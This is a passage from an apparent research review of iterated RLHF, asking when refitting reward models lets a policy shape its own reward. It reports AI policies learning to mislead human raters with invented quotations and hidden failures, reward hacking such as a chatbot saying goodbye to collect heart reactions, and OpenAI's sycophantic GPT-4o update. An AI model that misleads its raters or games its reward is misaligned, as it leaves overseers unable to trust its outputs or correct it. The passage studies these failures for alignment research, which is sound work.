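Wen and colleagues fixed the rewards before training and used the new ratings only to measure the outcome, so their study included no refit. But the figures suggest what a refit on those ratings would learn. If a reward model scores each output by the log-odds that a rater approves it, training raises the score of wrong answers by about 1.0 point in both question-answering settings, and that of wrong programs by about 0.8. These outputs are as wrong as before, so the refit would reward the policy for the quotations and the tidy arguments. Simulations of iterated RLHF don't test this. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, for instance, the model that labels the comparisons also defines what counts as good, so a policy cannot mislead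 it.

### How much of the effect comes from the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training code may account for much of the effect. For question answering, the code cut the passages so short that an AI model judged 86 to 88 per cent of the examples to lack enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. A policy trained this way can still learn to give convincing answers, but it has little chance of learning to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

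They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the policy the full passages, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward increased. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

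Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the policy. They also report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because real raters cannot check everything either. Both sides accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people.

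The criticism mainly concerns how often ordinary training produces misleading outputs. The rerun suggests that a policy able to learn the right answers may have much less to gain from persuasion, so the effect in a well-built system could be far smaller than the table implies. But the criticism doesn't invalidate the measurements of the raters, who had the full passage and, with the same task and time limit, made more mistakes about one policy's outputs than about another's. That finding is more important for a developer who plans to refit on such ratings, because the usual rater models assume that error rates don't depend on the policy.

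*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar evidence. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top evaluator rating to more than 80 per cent. On a test set of marketplace conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression. The increases were smaller on questions about politics, between about 4 and 10 per cent.

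### Help for raters

The white lines in the robot's scene fixed the problem by letting raters see what they had been missing. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether AI assistants can similarly help raters judge facts and arguments, and the results depend heavily on what the assistant shows them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They focused on 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided raters were right 69.3 per cent of the time, and raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3 per cent of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters, because they did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Such an assistant replaces some of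 the raters' errors with its own, and a reward model retrained on their ratings would learn from the assistant's errors instead.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and showing them evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. An assistant that also gave its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A developer who measures the value of assistance only before the first round could therefore be wrong about it a few rounds later.

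Letting raters question the model or do their own research does not reliably fix the problem either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them question a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. The participants were right 71 per cent of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both answers did not improve overall accuracy, although it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched a system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

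Debate had a clearer benefit in the largest of these experiments on arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a short debate between two copies of a strong AI model. When a single AI model argued for one answer, the study's stand-in for ordinary RLHF, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. Jain and colleagues had found no benefit from showing raters two opposed AI assessments, but they used cases where the AI itself was unsure, which may explain the difference.

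Approvals of wrong outputs are the errors that matter most for refitting. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain that these teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. They used weaker AI models to judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. Adding an AI critic cut mistaken approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings. It made no difference in the other two, because the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

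None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted ratings and then measured the raters again. The models that produced the outputs had not learned to mislead raters who had that help, so the gains could shrink once training begins. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026 with mixed results. Wells and colleagues found that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

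### When a misled rater makes the refit riggable

All these cases violate the assumption that a rater's chance of picking a response depends only on how good the two responses are. The previous section's flattery example showed how relying on this false assumption can shift what a learner expects to believe. But raters making the same mistake every time is not enough to make a refit riggable.

Even before training began, anyone who watched the false grasp through that camera would probably have taken it for a real one. With enough comparisons of every kind of clip, a reward model that can tell the clips apart will learn the same wrong score whichever policy made them. Similarly, the formula for G_obs does not include the policy. The policy exploits a wrong target here, but it has not changed it. The result was different in the flattery example because the learner gave answer A the same score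 whether or not the policy added flattery.

Real refits fall short of this ideal, and each shortfall gives the policy a way to change the score. One shortfall is that nobody has unlimited comparisons of every possible output, so a trick the policy never tries keeps whatever score the reward model predicts for it. If that score is low, showing the trick to trusting raters will raise it.

The reward model may also receive less information than the raters do. Suppose it receives an argument without the passage, as in Wen and colleagues' study, and so cannot distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. Suppose also that raters, who have the passage, prefer an argument with a genuine quotation to one with no quotation 90 per cent of the time, and prefer one with an invented quotation 65 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the policy's quotations are invented, arguments with quotations win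 87.5 per cent of comparisons, and the refit scores them 1.9 points above those without. If four fifths are invented, they win 70 per cent and the gap falls to 0.8 points. An honest argument with a genuine quotation then loses 1.1 points because of the policy's other outputs. In this example the fabrications lower the score of the style the policy uses, so a policy that can rig a refit does not necessarily gain by it.

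Lang and colleagues keep the rater's belief fixed, but people who rate many rounds of outputs also learn what to expect. In the CUDA example, a rater who is evenly divided about what a silent log means rates a hidden failure 2 points above an openly logged one. A rater who has learned that this agent always attempts the installation will be sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, and will rate it 1 point below the logged one. The two outputs are the same in both cases, so the 3-point change in the gap D comes from the agent's earlier conduct. An agent that often stopped after the driver would keep raters' suspicion low, and its occasional hidden failures would continue to score well.

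A policy that misleads raters can therefore change what the reward model learns, and the change doesn't average out, since nothing in these examples offsets it. But these examples don't show that training rewards the policy for causing that change. In Wen and colleagues' study the reward never changed, so the policy gained from a persuasive argument only because the existing reward already favoured it. The robot hand did train alongside a changing reward model, but its reward for each movement depended only on the model's current scores, not on how the clip would affect later ones. Raters approved movements that looked like a grasp, and the policy learned to make more of them.

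## Assistants whose reward models are refit in rounds

A policy can change what a reward model learns even when raters judge every output correctly. This matters for chat assistants because developers have often retrained the reward model on the assistant's latest outputs. In most experiments, this retraining corrects errors that earlier policies had learned to exploit, but it can fail when the policy's outputs become too similar or when the reward model is too simple.

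### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. Paid workers chatted with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. For one dataset they picked the more helpful response, and for another they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

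The first comparisons, 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmfulness, were between responses from a model without any RLHF. The developers fitted a reward model to them and used it to choose which responses to show workers, usually picking the best of 16. This gave another 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmfulness. They then ran the usual loop of comparing, refitting and training for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week. Each time, they combined the new comparisons with all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on them, and trained a new policy against it instead of continuing to train the old one.

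The loop added 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness and none on harmfulness. RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so the developers showed workers several versions of the policy at once.

An earlier test had given Bai and colleagues a reason to refit the reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one of the two and scored it with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of very good responses in the data, and a trained policy could supply such responses.

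Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of the process. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, eventually totaling more than 1.4 million. Before each new round of training, it gathered comparisons of its latest models' outputs, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

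Meta refit two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each was refit on all the comparisons Meta had collected for that purpose. The developers also mixed in public comparisons of other models' outputs, which they thought might make the reward models harder to exploit.

The developers trained five versions of the policy. In the earlier rounds, they generated several answers to each prompt with the latest version, used the best available reward model to select one, and trained the policy to imitate the selected answers. They later added reinforcement learning. Up to the third version, they used only answers selected in the previous round, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best answers from all previous rounds fixed this. The policy had lost a skill, so the episode is not evidence of a fault in the reward model.

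Meta also started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would have the chat model's knowledge. A reward model without that knowledge could give high scores to invented facts, much like the invented quotations in the previous section. But if the checkpoint comes from the policy in training, the policy can affect both the next reward model's starting weights and its training data.

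These recipes date from 2022 and 2023, and laboratories may well use different ones now. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls repeated refitting the state of the art, but the four laboratory reports it cites for this also date from those two years. Researchers still study much the same loop. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), for example, describes a version that keeps all the earlier comparisons.

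### The case for fresh comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. A program that knew the true reward labelled the clips, so no label was wrong, but the reward model still captured only part of the true reward. In the game of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. This is probably because clips from early in training show many lost points and few won ones. If the agent kept sending new clips for comparison, they would eventually show the difference between a rally that leads nowhere and one that wins a point.

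Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem in language models. A large reward model played the part of the raters and defined the true score. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a policy trained against them. Gao and colleagues tracked how far the policy had moved using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

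R(d) = d × (α − β ln d).

The constant α reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The true score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Training beyond that point makes the outputs worse, even as the learned reward model scores them higher.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

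The formula also gives a prediction for refitting. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a refit before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

A single round's gain is βd at the distance d where it peaks. Four rounds covering the same distance would therefore multiply that gain by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

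A developer could instead collect many more comparisons of the original policy's outputs. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show, in theory and experiments, that the gain in true score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 11 per cent.

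The theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which responses are good. A refit breaks this assumption because the policy that writes the new pairs has already learned from earlier comparisons. Fresh comparisons might therefore be more useful than the same number of old ones.

Bai and colleagues tested this with human raters. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of their project, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages, with all other settings the same. The raters clearly preferred the second policy. Its training mixture included responses that a reward model had selected in the second stage, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the weekly loop. The loop also did not eliminate overoptimisation, since raters' preferences between successive versions of the policy still did not match the reward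 models' predictions.

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues compared versions of the loop that differed in what passed from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for raters. Each version ran for four rounds, with comparisons collected on 1,000 instructions per round. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

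| What carries over | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All of them, only the newest, or a fixed-size sample from every round | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The newest, a combination of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the original, continue from the latest, or start in between | Restarting was the most reliable |

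The first round showed the familiar overoptimisation, with the average true score falling below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original stayed above zero at similar divergences, whichever comparisons the developers kept. Keeping all the comparisons helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues also found that the learned scores moved closer to the true ones with each refit. Most methods improved little after the third round, however, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

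Continuing from the latest policy went much worse. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policies' outputs had become less varied. A policy with little variety in its outputs is unlikely to produce the ones that a better reward model would score highly. Starting from a policy in between improved results on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

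This limits the prediction by Gao and colleagues, whose formula assumes that the policy keeps moving away from its starting point and learns equally well in every round. Continuing from the latest policy fits the first assumption but violates the second. Restarting the policy each round works better, but then the distance it moves no longer accumulates across rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also kept all the data and restarted the policy each time. After three rounds, its 7-billion-parameter policy beat policies trained without fresh comparisons.

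Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the loop would converge. They borrow the concept of performative stability from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it and refitting on the results gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting reaches a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs and certain other conditions hold. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet the condition on small changes, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal.

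### Why honest labels do not make a refit unriggable

Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points for every extra 100 words. A 200-word answer is actually 1 point better than a 100-word one, but a 400-word answer is 1 point worse than a 300-word one. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and compare as many answers as the developer likes.

In the first round, the policy writes mostly short answers. Nine tenths of the comparisons are between answers of 100 and 200 words, and one tenth are between answers of 300 and 400. The longer answer wins 68 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer answers, and in the second round the proportions are reversed.

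| Comparisons used in the fit | How often the longer answer wins | Learned points per extra 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 68% | +0.78 |
| Second round only | 32% | −0.78 |
| Both rounds equally | 50% | 0 |

The expected gap D in reward between a 200-word answer and a 100-word one is 0.78 points after refitting on one policy's outputs and −0.78 after refitting on the other's. The refit is therefore riggable by about 1.6 points, even though no rater was misled and no comparison was missing.

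The example also suggests why keeping old comparisons helps. If the developer uses only the newest ones, the policy may swing between answers that are too short and answers that are too long. With both rounds in the data, the reward model stops rewarding length, so the policy can no longer exploit length. But the reward model also stops scoring 200-word answers above 100-word answers, even though the longer ones are better. A reward model that could score each length separately would learn both gaps correctly from either round.

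An ordinary calibration check would not reveal the problem. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated, meaning that their predicted preferences matched how often workers chose each response. The reward model in the example also passes this check, since after the first round it correctly predicts that the longer answer will win 68 per cent of the time. But the prediction is correct only on average, and the model is wrong about both kinds of comparison.

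Gauthier and colleagues derive a general formula for how a refit depends on the policy. When the policy makes a pair of responses more likely, the reward model's weights shift in proportion to the difference between the preference it predicts for that pair and the raters' true preference. If the model predicts every preference correctly, and nothing else affects the fit, the policy cannot change the result. An imperfect model shifts whenever the policy writes more of the pairs that the model gets wrong. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the fit has a single best solution, which large neural networks generally lack, so the formula is only a guide to real reward models.

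A limited number of comparisons adds to the effect, because the reward model must extrapolate scores for outputs that the policy rarely produces.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate the problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it so that, for prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

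Given pairs of otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its ratings scored the one with "AI" higher in 77 per cent of such pairs, by an average of 0.6 points. Training against that reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 to 100 per cent. People who rated the policy's answers in a survey also mostly chose those with the word, so the result did not depend on having an AI rater.

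Each rating was reasonable, because the answers with "AI" were better. The comparisons recorded which answer won but not why, so the reward model partly rewarded the word itself. When Hahm and colleagues used a policy whose answers were about equally good with and without the word, training did not make the word more common. The score the reward model gives the word therefore appears to depend on how the policy that wrote the answers tends to use it.

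### When a refit corrects an error and when it entrenches one

Suppose a reward model overrates some kind of output and the policy learns to produce it. A refit corrects the error if the new comparisons bring the score down, but entrenches it if the score stays too high or rises further.

When the labels are honest, the evidence mostly shows that retraining corrects the reward model's errors. In tests by Christiano and colleagues, agents that kept receiving new comparisons avoided the failures of those that did not. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, learned scores moved closer to the true ones with each round. Where policies failed to recover, the reward model may have improved while the policy could no longer respond to it, so these cases are not clear evidence that errors became entrenched in the reward model.

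The evidence from human raters is less direct. Bai and colleagues report that people preferred the policies from later rounds, but a policy can improve overall while a particular error gets worse. They also suspect that their workers became more skilled during the project. The workers' standards may have changed too. Models from before RLHF scored closer together than in an earlier study, possibly because workers had become used to better ones. Simulations avoid these problems, but Gao and colleagues point out that they also leave out cases where raters' choices only appear to match what the raters want. If raters make the same mistake as the reward model, new comparisons will confirm that mistake.

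Even if raters can recognise a flaw, their choices show how much they dislike it only when exactly one of the two responses has it. If both have it, its effect on the two scores cancels out. When a policy draws two responses independently and a share q of its outputs have the flaw, a share 2q(1 − q) of comparisons pair a flawed response with an unflawed one. This share is 50 per cent when half the outputs have the flaw, 9.5 per cent when 95 per cent do, and 2 per cent when 99 per cent do. It falls to zero when the policy exploits an error in every output, which leaves no comparisons that could correct the error.

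In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, every answer eventually contained "AI", so new comparisons between the policy's own answers could not have shown whether the word made an answer better. The older comparisons, which had trained the reward model to favour the word, would still have been in the data if the developers kept them.

Showing raters outputs from several versions of the policy, as Anthropic and Meta did, makes useful comparisons more likely. Comparing the policy's outputs with a fixed reference policy's could do the same. But according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, the usual loop relies only on the policy's own randomness for variety.

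Anthropic's assistant had a flaw of this kind. Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Workers had been choosing the more harmful response at each turn, so the data contained few good answers to harmful requests. A plain refusal earned a very high harmlessness score, and the reward model had little chance to learn that explaining why the request was harmful would be better. The weekly loop collected only helpfulness comparisons, so it added no direct evidence about how to answer harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the policy on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that workers in future pick the best response to harmful requests.

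A reward model can also be too simple to represent the correction. In a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learned to score them from the 50 most recent examples. The policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away, exploiting errors that the refits failed to remove. This was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true scores, and a larger network often did much better. Wolf and colleagues also found that larger reward models gave better results. Laboratories use far larger reward models than either study, but human preferences are also much harder to represent than the scores in the simulation.

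A remedy can also make the responses worse in other ways. Hahm and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they tried, including repeated refitting, fully solved the problem without lowering response quality. Similarly, when the reward model in the length example stops rewarding long answers, it also stops identifying some answers that are too short.

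## Rewards learned from the reactions of real users

A company with a popular assistant can get feedback from its users more cheaply than from paid raters. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, leave hearts, copy answers, and keep or delete the code the assistant writes. Developers can turn these reactions into a reward, train the assistant on it, release the new version, and collect the next batch of reactions.

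Paid raters judge everything they are assigned, whereas users choose when to react, usually to a single response with nothing to compare it to, and then go on using the assistant. A policy can therefore affect its own feedback by changing who reacts, what they react to, or what they come to want.

### Satisfied users who stay silent

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 600 of them are satisfied. If 5 per cent of the satisfied users and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones react, the developer receives 30 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, so 43 per cent of reactions are positive. A new policy then doubles the response rate of the satisfied users without satisfying anyone new. The positive share rises to 60 per cent, which matches the true share of satisfied users because both groups now react at the same rate, but the rise does not reflect any increase in satisfaction.

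A developer who knows the response rates can correct for them by dividing the number of reactions from each group by that group's rate:

| Policy | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs | Positive share | Estimated satisfied users | Estimated dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 40 | 43% | 30 / 0.05 = 600 | 40 / 0.10 = 400 |
| New | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 / 0.10 = 600 | 40 / 0.10 = 400 |

The rates must come from the current policy. With the old rates, the new policy's 60 thumbs-ups would imply 1,200 satisfied users, more than the total number of people who use the assistant. A developer would have to measure the rates again after each release, for example by repeatedly asking a random sample of users until nearly all of them answer.

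In terms of scores, if satisfied users react at rate a and dissatisfied users at rate b, then

log-odds that a reaction is positive = log-odds that a user is satisfied + ln(a/b).

Doubling a or halving b adds 0.69 points. A policy could halve b by ending conversations before dissatisfied users find out what is wrong with the answer.

This error does not always make a refit riggable. If the policy doubles a by adding a request for a thumbs-up to its answers, a reward model whose input includes the request can learn to score such answers 0.69 points higher, whichever policy wrote them. The target is wrong, as with the robot's false grasp, but the policy has not changed it. The refit becomes riggable when the response rate depends on something missing from the reward model's input, such as a button-pressing habit that the assistant has encouraged in users for weeks. The same answer then gets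 a different score depending on which policy those users have been using.

Correcting for response rates also doesn't account for people who have left. If half of the dissatisfied users give up on the assistant, the original rates produce 30 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, again a positive share of 60 per cent. The correction gives 600 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied users, which is right for those who remain but omits the 200 people whom the assistant served worst.

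Some products record only positive reactions, which makes silence harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of copying an answer. In their model, a user copies an answer only if the user is satisfied and also inclined to act, so

P(copy) = P(satisfied) × P(acts).

If users copy three answers in every hundred, it could mean that 60 per cent of users are satisfied and 5 per cent of those copy the answer, or that 30 per cent are satisfied and 10 per cent of those copy it. A developer who treats every silent user as dissatisfied would be wrong in both cases.

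Wang and colleagues train one estimator for satisfaction and another for the tendency to act, and combine them to estimate the probability that each silent user is satisfied. If 60 per cent of users are satisfied and 5 per cent are inclined to act, that probability is 0.57/0.97, or about 59 per cent. The 970 silent users then count as 570 satisfied ones, and adding the 30 who copied gives a total of 600. The total is still 600 if the tendency to act doubles.

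Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. The overall number of copies cannot show whether they are, so the estimators must rely on how copying varies between prompts and responses. For example, people often copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk. The method learned accurate reward models from three public datasets in which the researchers hid some of the known ratings by simulating who would react. No policy was trying to raise the response rate in these tests, so they don't show how well the method works when one does.

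### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see the behaviour was not what it wanted, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

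OpenAI combined several changes in this update, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company presents the added signal, the change in behaviour, and its pre-release test results as fact.

OpenAI is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two accounts reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that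 signal mattered. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, without these qualifications.

Before release, the new model's offline evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win thumbs-up ratings would be expected to do well on these measures even if its advice had become worse.

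OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try early versions, and change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

Data from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, support the suspicion about thumbs ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. For example, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, or dictated messages to a romantic partner word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to cause such effects received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

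The share of thumbs-up ratings was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had sent messages or made judgments that were not really their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect such harm mainly when users notice it.

The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who feel that the assistant understands them may also be more likely to press the button, which could explain part of the difference. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with this potential became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why, but suggest that new releases may change who uses Claude, who gives feedback and how users behave. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes,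 users may complain about those mistakes less often, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback.

A reward model trained for the broader aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not share the apparent bias. Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing from more responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so using this model's scores would not have removed the problem, though using users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have made it worse.

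### Training on predicted hearts

Meta has published a fuller account of training on user reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, a heart that users can attach to a message. They chose it partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Users with a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for the same difference in thumbs-ups.

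Users give a heart to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. Han and colleagues took a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They treated messages without a heart as negative examples, so the reward model could not distinguish satisfied users who gave no heart from dissatisfied ones.

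The reward model predicted heart reactions well. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals because users seldom reward them with hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They compared the versions in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

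| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The policy learned to hack the reward by saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly when users typed gibberish, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

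But these farewells probably explain little of the gain. Even if adding a "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the rise in farewells from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of responses would increase hearts by only about 2 per cent. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Longer answers don't explain the gain either, because Han and colleagues kept the trained versions' average length within 2 per cent of the baseline's.

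It is unclear whether the new versions satisfied more people. An increase of 28 per cent means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The live test cannot show whether 28 per cent more users were satisfied, or whether the same number were satisfied but were 28 per cent more likely to leave a heart. The helpfulness reward model, which was trained on expert annotators' choices, scored the aggressive version 16 per cent lower.

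Han and colleagues trained the reward model on earlier versions' messages and did not refit it on the new ones. Refitting it could have corrected the error if users ignored the unnecessary farewells. It could also have strengthened the preference for a cheerful tone if people drawn to companionship became a larger share of users.

### A new checkpoint every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, runs a much faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes displays it as a suggestion, which the user can accept or reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step.

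Tab has no separate reward model. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only when users would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Together these figures imply that, for the same number of requests, users accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

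That was the purpose of the reward, and it avoids the problem of silent users because it counts a response to every suggestion shown. But the policy still chooses which suggestions to show, so if it wrongly stops making some useful kind of suggestion, users can't correct the mistake through their reactions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions before release. In A/B tests, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

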